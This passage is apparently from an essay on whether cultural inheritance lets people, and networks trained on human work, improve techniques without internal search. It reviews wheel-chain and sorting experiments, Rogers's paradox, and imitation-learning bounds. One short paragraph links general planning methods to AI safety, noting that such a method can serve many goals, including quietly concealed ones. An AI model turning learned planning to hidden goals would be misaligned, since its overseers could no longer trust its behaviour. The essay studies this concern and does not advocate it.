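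Högberg and colleagues call the original set-up flawed because participants practise building wheels but are then tested on comparing wheels that someone else has designed. They conclude that the participants did come to understand the wheel.

### What the tests ask for

Suppose a participant notices that her fastest wheels all had their weights near the axle. She can write that wheels go faster with the weights there, and score well for inertia. Her theory is correct, but it only describes her best wheels. To do well on the pairs, she has to predict which of two wheels would be faster when she may have built neither. If causal understanding means predicting the effects of changes, the pairs come closer to measuring it.

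Another weakness of the written theories is that participants in Gothenburg read the previous person's theory before writing their own. They could therefore copy a correct sentence down the chain without understanding any more than before. Theory grades also depend on effort. They fell in the fifth generation, and Högberg and colleagues suggest that those participants lacked motivation because they knew nobody would read what they wrote.

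The pairs also have problems. A "no difference" option misleads someone who expects every answer to be right some of the time, but someone who believes that the centre of mass doesn't matter needs it to express that belief. Without it, she has to guess, and some of her guesses will earn points for knowledge she doesn't have.

The Gothenburg result also suggests that the "no difference" option doesn't fully explain why Lille and Lyon disagreed, because Högberg's team removed it and still found no link between the pairs and speed. Test length may matter more. With ten questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, and using 24 questions of the same kind instead would cut the random error in the percentage score by about a third. The wheels also differed. Lyon used a steel axle and Lille a wooden one, and the top speed was about 230 metres per hour in Lyon, 210 in Gothenburg and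 154 in Lille.

People can improve the wheel without fully understanding how it works, and whether they understand it better by the end depends on how they are asked. The Lille result is too fragile to show that understanding *never* grows along with a technology. The objection from culture doesn't require such a strong claim, but it does require an example closer to the techniques people inherit than a wheel that students spent about 20 minutes with.

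### Hadza bows

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the question among the Hadza, a people of north-central Tanzania, some of whom still live largely by hunting and gathering. (Boyd had also worked on the Lille wheel.) More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and hunters use bows to get most of the meat the Hadza eat. The bows are powerful; in one archery contest with ten Hadza men, drawing the bow took a force equal to about 70% of a man's body weight.

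A bow is also harder to design than a wheel with four weights. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* explains that a bow stores elastic energy in materials such as wood and converts it into the motion of the arrow. How well it does this depends on many features that affect one another, and a change that makes the arrow faster may make the bow worse in other ways.

According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked separately whether a greater draw weight (a stronger pull) and a greater brace height (the distance between the string and the inside of the bow) would make the arrow go faster, slower or neither. In mechanical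 terms, a stronger pull usually makes the arrow faster because the archer puts more energy into the bow, while a greater brace height usually makes it slower because the string pushes the arrow over a shorter distance.

Harris, Boyd and Wood compared the bow makers' answers with experimental and engineering research on bows. The bow makers understood some trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men did not give better answers than younger ones. No group of experts stood out, although earlier research had reported that the Hadza regard some people as especially skilled.

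The study can't rule out that people learn how bows work by making them, because it included no beginners. Hadza boys start imitating their elders' bow making as young as three, so a 15-year-old may have had a decade of practice. If people learn most of what practice can teach them in those years, scores would be flat from 15 to 77 even though they had learned a great deal. Participants also had to predict in words the effect of one change at a time, and a man may handle a trade-off well when carving a bow without being able to state it.

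ASU News quotes Harris as saying that the two accounts need not exclude each other, and that bow makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of some parts of the technology than of others. Boyd drew the narrower conclusion that a complex technology can evolve with only partial causal understanding.

This study gives the objection its best example. The bow makers inherited a design that works, and they make it well without being able to fully explain it. But the interviews don't show how they make it, because bow makers who work in different ways could give the same answer about brace height. A bow maker who bends a half-finished bow, sees that one limb is too stiff, shaves it and bends it again is correcting an error, much as a thermostat does. If he makes two bows and keeps the one that shoots better, he is searching in the world. If he pictures several ways of saving a cracked piece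 of wood and picks one, he is searching in his head.

### Search without understanding

People can search without causal understanding, so a lack of understanding doesn't imply a lack of search. A student who knows no physics can search by trying wheels at random and going back to the fastest. Another student, who has learned that compact wheels roll faster, can use that understanding to push all four weights inwards without considering other options. A third can enter the four numbers she inherited, which requires neither search nor understanding. If anything, people who don't understand a system need more search to improve it, because they have no other way to rule out bad options.

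The students in Lille did external search by trying wheels, comparing their speeds and deciding what to try next. These decisions were especially important because students passed on their last two wheels, whether or not those were their best. A student who found an excellent wheel on her second trial had to return to it in one of her last two trials for the next student to see it. Derex and colleagues attribute the improvement to the selective retention of good changes over generations. That is a fair description of the chain as a whole, but individual students did the selecting, using the speeds they saw on a screen.

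The students also did not explore at random. A chain of five has only 25 trials, which can cover about 0.12% of the possible wheels. Students mostly chose wheels whose centre of mass was at the axle or above it on the downhill side, where the faster wheels are. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not part of the team, told Scientific American, "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques."

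Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, tested this more directly by controlling what there was to understand. Their first experiment put 450 people into chains of five and gave them one of three tasks:

- a simulated version of the Lille wheel, which they could watch rolling
- four sliders with no mention of a wheel, but with the same payoff for every setting
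- four sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random among the settings

When the payoffs were shuffled, each setting's payoff was unrelated to its neighbours', so there was no pattern to understand and nobody could predict what an untried setting would pay. Average payoffs still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, with a maximum of 40 pence per trial. The rise was about 1.6 pence with the regular sliders and 1.2 with the wheel.

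This is much stronger evidence that improvement can happen without causal understanding than flat test scores are. It also shows how much such improvement depends on search. Suppose one setting in ten gives a very good result. Five random trials have a 41% chance of hitting such a setting at least once, and 25 trials have a 93% chance. The chain benefits only if somebody notices the good result and returns to that setting.

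The shuffled task also comes close to isolating external search. Its outcomes followed no pattern, so participants could gain nothing from internal search, that is, from imagining how an untried setting would perform. They only had to try settings and compare the payoffs. This supports the objection a little, because it shows that people can improve a solution, as well as reuse one, without planning ahead in their heads. But improving it took repeated trials with feedback, which a performer facing an unfamiliar task may not get.

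Understanding did speed things up. People with the regular sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial than people with the shuffled ones. Part of this was a lucky head start, because people like symmetrical settings, and symmetrical wheels always rolled while lopsided ones failed about two times in three. So Saral and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 450 people, in which one weight was heavier than the others and the goal was to make the wheel roll as *slowly* as possible without stopping. The advantage of having a pattern to learn shrank to about 4 pence, and most of it came in the first three generations. A rough idea of what works is more useful when most options are bad than it is near the best solution, where a small change can stop the wheel.

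People who could watch the wheel did no better in either experiment than people who had the plain sliders. This fits poorly with the technical-reasoning account, which gives physical intuition a special role. But people only had to tune an existing design, and Saral and colleagues note that creating something new may require more reasoning.

Physical intuition did change people's first trial, before they had any feedback. Those who knew they were adjusting a wheel tended to put its centre of mass towards the downhill side when they wanted speed and towards the uphill side when they wanted slowness. A fixed habit would not explain this, because the placement changed with the goal. They may have imagined a few wheels rolling and picked the most promising, which would be internal search, or they may have used a simple rule, such as putting the weight on the side where they wanted the wheel to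 turn.

These studies don't show which, because none measured how many options people considered before acting. In Gothenburg, the experimenter asked some participants about their reasoning, but to see whether talking about it improved their understanding. The researchers analysed speeds, test scores and theory grades. Harris, Boyd and Wood recorded bow makers' predictions, but not their thoughts while carving.

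Participants in the wheel task could have succeeded without search. Someone near the end of a chain could have entered the faster of her two inherited settings five times and got most of the available speed. But in all three cities, the first trial after a handover tended to be a little slower than the trials before it, apparently because people wanted to try something of their own.

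## Sorting procedures passed down through twelve generations

Students in the wheel experiments inherited settings, but many techniques can't be reduced to settings because each step depends on how the last one turned out. A baker, for example, kneads until the dough stops sticking, which takes longer on some days than on others. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested how well people pass on such procedures.

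Each participant saw six images in a row and had to put them into an arbitrary hidden order. Participants could compare any two images, which swapped places if they were in the wrong order and otherwise stayed put. Participants earned more for finding the order with fewer comparisons.

The researchers recruited 3,450 people online and arranged them in ten pairs of populations, each with 12 generations. Both populations in a pair started from the same 15 people, who worked alone. After that, newcomers learned from people in the previous generation, who had each left a written description and a demonstration of their strategy. In one population of each pair, newcomers could see how well the potential teachers had scored, and they chose up to three from a sample of eight. In the other, the scores were hidden.

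### Selection sort and gnome sort

Two procedures accounted for 80% of the participants whose strategy the researchers could identify. *Selection sort* compares the first position with each of the other five, which brings the right image to the front. It then compares the second position with each of the remaining four, and so on. This always takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons in the same order. A participant can make them all without noticing which pairs swapped.

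In *gnome sort*, the participant's next comparison depends on whether the last pair swapped. She starts at the left and compares neighbouring images, moving one place to the right as long as nothing swaps. When a pair swaps, the image that moved left may belong further left, so she compares it with its new left-hand neighbour and keeps going left until a pair fails to swap. Then she returns to where she turned back and continues to the right.

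Suppose the row is 1 2 3 4 6 5, where the numbers stand for the hidden ranks:

- The first four comparisons (positions 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5) produce no swaps.
- The fifth, at positions 5–6, swaps the 6 and the 5.
- The sixth goes back to positions 4–5, to check whether the 5 belongs further left. Nothing swaps.

She remembers turning back at the end of the row, so she knows after six comparisons that she has finished. If she had forgotten, she would have had to check positions 5–6 again. A row already in order takes five comparisons, and a reversed one takes 15. The average over all 720 possible rows is about 11.

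Gnome sort is therefore never slower than selection sort and usually faster, but it is much harder to copy. Repeating a demonstration of selection sort move by move will sort any row, whereas repeating the six comparisons above will sort only 48 of the 720. To inherit gnome sort, a learner has to grasp the rule behind the moves, which is to go back after a swap. Thompson and colleagues found in a follow-up study that people picked up complex procedures mainly from demonstrations, although written descriptions helped too. So these learners had to reconstruct part of the technique, much as Osiurak and Reynaud supposed. They may have considered several rules and rejected those that didn't fit the demonstration, which would be internal search during learning, even though carrying out the procedure requires none.

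### How the harder procedure survived

Of the 150 people who worked alone, 16% used selection sort and 13% used gnome sort. Most used no procedure that the researchers could identify. By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations with hidden scores. Gnome sort dominated eight of the ten populations with visible scores, and more than half of the participants in their final two generations used it.

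Gnome sort spread even though most attempts to teach it seem to have failed. In the populations with visible scores, 85.2% of high performers had learned from a high performer, but 64.9% of the people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves.

A rough calculation shows how choosing teachers by their scores could make up for this. Suppose two of the 15 people in a generation use gnome sort, about the same share as among people working alone. A newcomer who sees the scores of eight of the 15 has an 80% chance of finding at least one gnome sorter. If she learns from that person and succeeds 35% of the time, about 28% of the next generation will use gnome sort, up from 13%. A newcomer who picks three teachers blindly has a 37% chance of getting a gnome sorter, and at the same success rate the share stays at 13%. In practice it would probably fall, since she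 wouldn't know which of her three teachers to follow.

In another follow-up, people practiced alone for 52 trials, as many as four generations had between them. They did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than those with visible ones. Even with visible scores, the average in the last four generations was 0.51 on a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1. Flawless selection sort scores 0.55, so many people evidently made mistakes or never learned a good procedure.

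The search behind a late gnome sorter's technique took place mostly before she arrived. A few people found the procedure by trying things out and perhaps by reasoning, and later participants kept it going by choosing teachers with high scores. A population can take on even more of the computation. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, had 600 people classify imaginary gemstones over ten generations. They modelled each person as looking at a random predecessor's verdict, keeping it if it fitted a few new test results well enough, and otherwise looking at someone else's. If an infinitely large population follows this rule, its verdicts come to reflect all the evidence anyone has seen, and much of the participants' behaviour was close to the model. However, these people inherited conclusions about particular gems, whereas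 gnome sort is a procedure that also works on rows nobody in the population has seen.

Culture can therefore give people an algorithm that they would not have invented. It is less clear that they could not have invented it, since 20 of the 150 people working alone did so in a short session. Small children can discover simpler procedures. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task* (2025), Yang, Thompson and Kidd asked 123 children aged four to nine to sort six cartoon bunnies by height while a wall hid them. With no instruction in how to sort, 54% of the children showed signs of selection sort or of shaker sort, which sweeps back and forth along the row. The test for selection sort was lenient, since it required only five comparisons in the right sequence. The researchers did not observe gnome sort. They suggest that it demands too much memory and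 backtracking from young children, but add that their method could have missed it.

### Inheriting a way to search

Gnome sort is a good example for the objection from culture because the participant never has to weigh one plan against another. The result of the last comparison and one remembered position determine the next move. In the backward sweep, the participant does a small external search by trying an image in one place after another until it fits, but this requires no internal search. One short rule also covers all 720 rows, whereas the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues assumes a separate policy for each situation.

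Other inherited procedures are themselves searches, as long division is on a small scale. In an interview with the AI company Imbue (2023), Thompson listed chess, driving and solving a Rubik's cube as examples of complex learned algorithmic behaviour. A chess teacher may tell a beginner to list the checks, captures and threats in a position, imagine the opponent's best reply to each, and only then choose a move. The beginner has inherited this method but still searches internally each time she uses it.

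Fault-finding is an inherited method of *external* search. If one of 64 components in a chain has failed, an untrained person might test them one by one. A trained technician tests the middle of the chain, rules out the half that works, and repeats this on the other, so she needs only six tests. She learned the halving rule from others, but nobody before her had searched this particular chain.

### How much of planning is inherited?

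If people inherit methods of searching, culture may also account for part of their general ability to plan. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that culture shapes how people think as well as what they think. She uses the term "cognitive gadgets" for mental mechanisms whose distinctive features come mainly from culture. Reading is her clearest example. Literate people have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading, but writing is only five or six thousand years old, which is too recent for genetic evolution to have produced them.

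Heyes makes the same argument about language, imitation and "mindreading", the ability to work out what others think. Some of her evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. The first group to learn a new sign language there had few signs for mental states. A second group learned the language after it had gained more of these signs, and they were more likely to pass a test of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. The first group was ten years older, so it should have done better if people learned about minds mainly by reflecting on their own.

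Heyes also counts choosing whom to learn from as a gadget. Many animals learn more from some individuals than from others, usually because of what catches their attention. People also follow explicit rules, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet, and Heyes thinks they learn these rules from one another. If so, the habit of choosing whom to learn from, which preserved gnome sort, was itself learned from other people.

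Heyes does not include planning among her case studies. Planning depends on executive functions, which include holding things in mind, resisting impulses and switching between tasks. Heyes originally placed these in a genetic "starter kit" that humans largely share with other animals, though genetic evolution has strengthened them in humans. Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel replied in a commentary published with her article that executive functions look like gadgets too, because they vary with upbringing and culture, and people who train them on one task rarely improve on others. Heyes now finds this plausible, although she wonders how wild animals would get enough social contact to develop theirs.

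Marco Del Giudice, another psychologist, was much more critical and objected to her use of twin studies, which estimate how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. Heyes had treated low estimates as a sign that a skill is cultural. But the estimates for interest in and aptitude for chess are about 40–50%, higher than the usual figures for mindreading, even though people invented chess. Heyes accepted that twin studies have limited value and that she had misreported one of them. She replied that her case for imitation rests on training experiments, and that mental processes specialised for chess count as gadgets.

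Del Giudice also complained that she overlooked a middle possibility, in which a mechanism reliably reaches a basic level with little input but needs learning to become fully competent. Planning seems most likely to develop this way. Weighing two routes home probably takes no instruction, but analysing a chess position four moves deep usually does.

More recent evidence also suggests a mixture. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave standard tests of executive function to 283 children and teenagers in Britain, Bolivia and the border region of Namibia and Angola. The tests included repeating a list of words backwards, and sorting cards by colour and then switching to shape. Children with little or no schooling responded very differently from British children, sometimes in kind as well as degree. The paper also describes an earlier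 study in which researchers asked unschooled Kpelle adults to sort cards in three different ways. Even with unlimited time and explanations, 84% never sorted them a third way, although they were farmers who managed well in their own society.

Kroupin and colleagues point to other research, with less arbitrary tasks, in which mostly unschooled adults were more flexible than schooled Westerners, so the results above don't show that schooling makes people more flexible in general. They conclude that the standard tests measure skills tied to schooling as well as universal capacities. Kroupin told the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025) that the capacities involved are "in part universal, but also in part culture-specific". None of the tests required comparing plans, so we can't use them to judge how much of that ability is inherited.

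Culture also gives people tools to plan with. According to OpenEvo's educational page *Mental Time Travel*, calendars, stories and science let people prepare for events decades away. Even in Wentworth's central example of general-purpose search, the grocery shopper starts by looking for a free slot in her calendar, an inherited tool that narrows her options.

### Inheritance and search together

People who use inherited know-how can also search internally. A chess player may have learned everything she knows from other people and still spend the whole afternoon comparing moves. More examples of inherited know-how therefore do little to show that people rarely search.

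A network trained on human work might likewise learn fixed recipes, conditional rules like gnome sort, or methods for comparing plans. Some chess networks trained on the output of a program that searches seem to have learned to look ahead themselves, in that their representations of future positions influence the move they choose.

The kind of technique a network learns also matters for safety. Gnome sort isn't useful for much besides putting things in order, but a method for comparing plans can serve many goals. For example, a player who learned to analyse positions in order to win can use the same analysis to let her six-year-old win without making it obvious.

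## What copying alone cannot do: changing environments and long sequences

The people who inherited gnome sort had an easy task because it stayed the same for all twelve generations and no row took more than 15 comparisons. Outside the laboratory, game animals move away and rivers change course, so a technique for getting food may stop working within a few generations. Many techniques also take hundreds of steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest.

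### Rogers's copiers

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) imagined a species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps are learners, who find out for themselves what works now, and the rest are copiers, who do whatever a random member of the previous generation did.

In a simplified version of the model, correct behaviour is worth *b*. Learners always behave correctly, but learning subtracts *c* from that benefit, while copying subtracts nothing. The environment changes between generations with probability *u*, and a change makes all earlier behaviour useless. A copier therefore succeeds only if the environment has not changed and the individual she copied was right.

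Let *p* be the share of copiers and *A* the share of the whole population that behaves correctly. The correct individuals are all the learners, plus those copiers who had a good model and no change:

*A* = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *u*)*A*

Solving for *A* gives the level at which it settles:

*A* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

A copier can expect to gain *b*(1 − *u*)*A*, and a learner gains *b* − *c*. With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.1, the numbers come out as follows:

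| Share of copiers | Share behaving correctly | Copier's gain | Learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 96% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 56% | 89% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 34% | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Copiers do well while they are rare, because nearly everyone they copy has just checked what works. This makes copying spread. But the more it spreads, the more often copiers copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. The two strategies break even when copiers make up about 56% of the population. Everyone then earns 0.8, which is exactly what they would all earn if nobody had ever copied anyone. In a population of copiers only, nobody notices when the environment changes, and *A* falls to zero. (In Rogers's own version, wrong behaviour also carries a penalty, but the share of copiers settles at the same level.)

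This result is now called Rogers's paradox, because people had assumed that an easier way of learning must leave a population better off. A textbook chapter, *Rogers' Paradox*, reruns the model as a simulation and shows that the result depends on the environment changing. If the environment never changes, copiers take over and get higher payoffs than the learners did.

Rogers expected some techniques to suit copying better than others. The foods available in an area may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to what to look for today. Hunting techniques are hard to discover by trial and error and shouldn't go out of date quickly, so people can safely copy them. The Hadza bow seems to fit this description. But the environment has to be very stable if nearly everyone copies. Rogers calculated that a population with 90% copiers could track its environment closely (a correlation of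 0.9) only if the environment changed no more than once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

The learners in this model don't have to search *internally*. Rogers's example of individual learning is a rat that tries an unfamiliar food and waits to see whether it gets ill, which is external search. So the model implies that some individuals must keep testing the environment, but not that any of them must plan.

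### Copying with a check

Human culture does seem to leave people better off, so the model must be missing something. Rogers listed several possible omissions. His copiers never improve what they copy, they don't prefer to copy successful people, and they can't decide case by case whether to copy or learn for themselves.

Boyd and Richerson, the advocates of the cultural niche, answered in 1995 that culture raises the average only if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Using copying to spread the effort of a discovery over many people isn't enough. The Leakey Foundation's *culture the engine of human adaptation* points out that this gives nobody a reason to innovate, since copying somebody else takes even less effort. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that the paradox remains even with age groups in the model.

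Selective learning does help. Experience occasionally gives someone accurate information with almost no effort, as when Charles Goodyear accidentally spilled some rubber. An animal that can't copy has to learn for itself even when that is difficult, but a person can learn when it is easy and copy the rest of the time. Becoming Human's *cumulative culture* uses the example of heating stone to make it easier to shape. Few people will stumble on a clear sign that this works, but everyone else can copy those who do. Most people then copy most of the time, and people still do better on average.

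Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a different rule, to copy first and learn individually only if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose that everyone in the example above follows this rule and can check whether a copied behaviour works without lowering their payoff. The copied behaviour works in nine generations out of ten, and their payoff is 1. In the tenth, they have to learn individually, and their payoff is 0.8. The average is 0.98, and it stays above 0.8 as long as checking lowers it by less than 0.18. Enquist and colleagues found that evolution would maintain this strategy unless copying is very unfaithful, the environment is highly variable, or copying lowers the payoff much more than individual learning does.

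Critical copying can fail when the copier misjudges the result. Cassava root, a staple food in the tropics, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by fermenting, drying and cooking it over several days. Some symptoms of eating poorly processed cassava appear only after many meals. A critical copier who skipped a step would taste the result, find it satisfactory and slowly poison her family. She does better to copy every step of such a technique without judging it, though she then depends on others having got it right.

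### Sixty generations of mixing

Cassava is also the motivating example for the simulation in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020). Each agent chooses one of ten options at each of ten steps, so there are ten billion possible techniques. An option loses value if it doesn't fit the choices made at the previous two steps, and on hard tasks it loses nearly all its value.

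Agents can think, and they differ in how far ahead they look. A near-sighted agent compares ten options for the current step. A long-sighted one compares up to 1,000 combinations, considering how each choice affects the next two steps. Miu and Morgan leave open whether agents do this by mental simulation or by trial and error, so thinking could represent internal or external search.

In the first generation, everyone thinks. After that the populations differ:

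- With *refinement*, each agent copies the whole technique of one random predecessor and then tries to improve it by thinking.
- With *recombination*, each agent assembles a technique step by step from several predecessors, favouring those with high total payoffs, and doesn't think at all.
- The third kind of population recombines first and then refines.

On hard tasks, long-sighted agents that only recombined did 12% better than those that recombined and then refined. Refinement improves an agent's own technique in the short run, but when everyone both recombines and refines, the population soon settles on nearly identical techniques that may be mediocre. Recombination alone keeps more variety. It also removes choices that work only when combined with unusual other choices, so almost any mixture of what remains is reasonably good. On easy tasks, agents that also refined in every generation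 did 2% better.

Intelligence still mattered a great deal. Among populations that used both methods, long-sighted agents beat near-sighted ones by 55% on hard tasks. Recombination can't introduce an option that nobody has, so later generations could work only with the options the first thinkers passed on, apart from lucky copying errors. Culture also added less than one might expect. Populations typically ended only about 10% above what an intelligent agent could do alone, partly because such agents already did so well.

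This is good evidence that a population can keep improving a technique for a long time while its members do not think for themselves. The improvement comes from favouring successful predecessors, as it did when people chose high-scoring teachers in the sorting experiment. But the task never changed in 60 generations. If the payoffs had changed in generation 30, the recombiners could only have tried new mixtures of old choices. Miu and Morgan also compared only two extremes, populations where only the first generation thinks and populations where everyone thinks in every generation. They expect a mixed population to do best.

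The benefit of copying also depends on how capable the copier is. In the simulations reported in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, evolution favoured copying most strongly among agents of moderate capacity, and more strongly in complex environments than in simple ones.

### Slips in a long routine

People can make mistakes even when carrying out an up-to-date technique, and small risks of error add up over a long task just as gaps in inherited know-how do. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error and no errors are corrected, a routine of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. If the performer notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

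Engineers meet this problem in imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the network to predict the expert's next action from what the expert saw. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that good predictions may not be enough, because the network's own actions determine what it sees next. A small mistake can lead it into a situation the expert never faced, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

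If the network errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would meet, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε. The bound grows with the square of *T* because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that can go wrong. In the worst case, where every step after the first mistake is also wrong, an error rate of 0.1% leads to an average of about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If mistakes didn't spread, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

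For years this was a standard argument that plain copying is unsuited to long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that it is too pessimistic in some important cases. The paper's analysis uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until they first disagree, the two go through the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. It shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, and under the right conditions it doesn't depend on the length of the task. The average loss then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of with its square. If the learner departs from the expert in 1% of runs, it loses at most 1 step on average in a run of 100 steps and 10 in a run of 1,000.

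The older bound remains correct for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues showed that a well-trained learner's error rate per step need not stay the same as tasks get longer. Their result applies to the training measure commonly used for language models, which penalizes a network more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The result also depends on three conditions, each of which matters for inherited technique.

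The learner must use the same rule, or at least the same weights, throughout the task. If it has to learn a separate policy for every step, the number of demonstrations it needs can again grow with the square of the task's length. Kneading dough for an hour repeats the same motions, so its length is harmless, while assembling a clock is closer to needing a separate policy for each step.

The expert must also be consistent. If she chooses at random among several actions, the quadratic dependence on sequence length can return, unless each choice has little effect on the final result.

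Finally, the learner must be able to represent what the expert does. If it can only approximate her, the shortfall can grow with the square of the sequence's length, as before. This could happen with an expert who plans, because more demonstrations won't help if working out her next move takes more computation than the network has. So although Foster and colleagues' result makes copying look much better for long routines, it can't show that a network without search could copy an expert who searches.

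Their experiments illustrate the difference between a long task and a hard one. They trained networks to copy expert networks at making a stick figure walk and at playing the Atari game BeamRider. Longer runs did not noticeably widen the gap between copy and expert. Walking for longer, for example, takes more of the same skill. But when the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, copies did worse on longer strings, which are harder to close and required a more complex expert network.

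### Recovering without a plan

A performer who can recover from mistakes doesn't need to avoid all of them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, a training method that teaches a network to recover. The network first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it encountered. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process.

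After enough rounds, the network has been trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. If a single mistake can lose at most *k* steps once the expert takes over, the bound on the total steps lost falls from *T*²ε to *kT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the network itself gets into. When an expert could get back on course within a few steps, *k* stays small however long the task is. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

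Behaviour cloning resembles learning pottery from films of a master at work. A potter who has only seen perfect pots may not know what to do when the wall of hers starts to lean. DAgger resembles an apprenticeship, in which the potter makes that mistake with her teacher beside her and learns to press gently on the leaning side. When a wall leans again, she can respond to what she sees and doesn't need to imagine several ways of saving the pot and choose between them.

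Such a performer may not need to copy the expert closely. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the expert's first action is complicated but the second can correct a bad first one. A learner working only from recordings has to master the complicated action, while one who can ask the expert for help after its own mistakes can do the first step badly and learn the simple correction. The example is artificial, and they also proved that asking the expert offers no general advantage for long tasks under their conditions. But the example fits crafts in which the hand movements are hard to imitate and the faults are easy to see.

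Feedback can correct a mistake only if it arrives in time and the mistake is reversible. A bow maker can shave a stiff limb a little more, but she can't put wood back on a limb that is too thin, and the cassava cook learns of her mistake months too late. Both have to avoid such errors, either by following the inherited steps exactly or by thinking ahead.

### Generations of learning agents

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) built populations of artificial agents that combine copying with exploration. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. They could watch a member of an earlier generation act in the same environment, but got no reward for imitating it. They learned to use what they saw only because doing so raised their own scores.

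Agents faced three tasks. In the first, they had to guess the next digit in an arbitrary sequence. In the second, they moved around a 7-by-7 grid, seeing only a 3-by-3 patch in front of them, and had to visit goals in an unknown order. In the third, a version of the travelling salesperson problem, they had to find a short route through a set of cities when the locations of some or all of the cities were hidden.

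Cook and colleagues tried two kinds of generation. In the first, which resembles handing down skills, each generation was a complete training run, and every new agent started from random weights. In the second, which resembles handing down knowledge, the weights stayed fixed after initial training, and agents passed on what they had found out about a particular sequence or map during a few attempts at it.

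In both versions, later generations outperformed single agents with the same total experience in one lifetime. On the digit task, agents with new weights needed only one round of learning from predecessors to beat an agent trained for five generations' worth of time. On the travelling salesperson task, they needed two rounds and improved less after that.

Inherited knowledge was only part of the reason. An agent that trains for a long time tends to settle on its early habits and stop improving, and starting again with fresh weights avoids this. Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of a single agent's network during training helped even without predecessors. Agents that had both predecessors and resets did best, so learning from predecessors seems to provide a separate benefit.

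The agents did a lot of exploring on their own. The demonstrator was always visible at first, then less and less often, until it was gone by the end. Averaged over the whole schedule, it was absent about half the time. The researchers chose this schedule, so the figure doesn't show how little exploration would have been enough.

A better test varied the teacher's accuracy. In the fixed-weights version, before agents could learn from one another, they trained alongside a demonstrator that knew the right answers but sometimes got them wrong on purpose. When the demonstrator was too accurate, agents came to rely on it and made less progress over the generations, and when it was too erratic, they never learned to use a teacher. The demonstrator that worked best was imperfect on both tasks, but it was more accurate on the grid, where finding and following another agent is difficult. On the digit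 task, some populations went on to outperform the demonstrators they had trained with.

All this exploration might have been external search, although some agents do learn to plan without a teacher. Part of the selection also happened outside the agents. On the grid, the researchers picked the best performer of each generation for the next to copy, so newcomers didn't have to work out whom to follow.

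### How many people have to search

Rogers's model suggests that a culture needs a lot of individual search. With the numbers used earlier, the population would do best if about two-thirds of its members were learners, but even then it would average only 0.82, against 0.80 with no copying. This mix would not last, because copiers would average 0.86, and learners would switch to copying until everyone averaged 0.80 again.

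Most of this need comes from the assumption that copiers choose whom to copy at random. If they can instead recognize who was successful in the previous generation, ten learners are enough for a population of 1,000. The other 990 are right whenever the environment hasn't just changed, which is 90% of the time, and the population averages 0.899. If the ten learners disappear, the population continues as before until the next change, after which nobody knows what to do.

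So the share of people who search can be very small if others can tell whose results are worth copying. But the ten learners earn 0.8 while everyone else earns 0.9, so they will give up searching unless someone rewards them for their discoveries or searching happens to be easy for them. Critical copying avoids this problem because nobody specializes in searching. Anyone may have to search, but only when the inherited technique has failed.

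A population can also divide the work so that each person does only a small share. In the gemstone experiment by Hardy and colleagues, each generation got only four new laboratory results for each possible classification of a gem. The results were unreliable: they were positive 60% of the time when the classification was true and 30% of the time when it was false. Four such results leave a person quite unsure. After ten generations there had been 40 results for each classification, and a newcomer could benefit from the earlier ones through her predecessors' verdicts.

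## Chess and Sokoban networks: learning from a searcher and from reward alone

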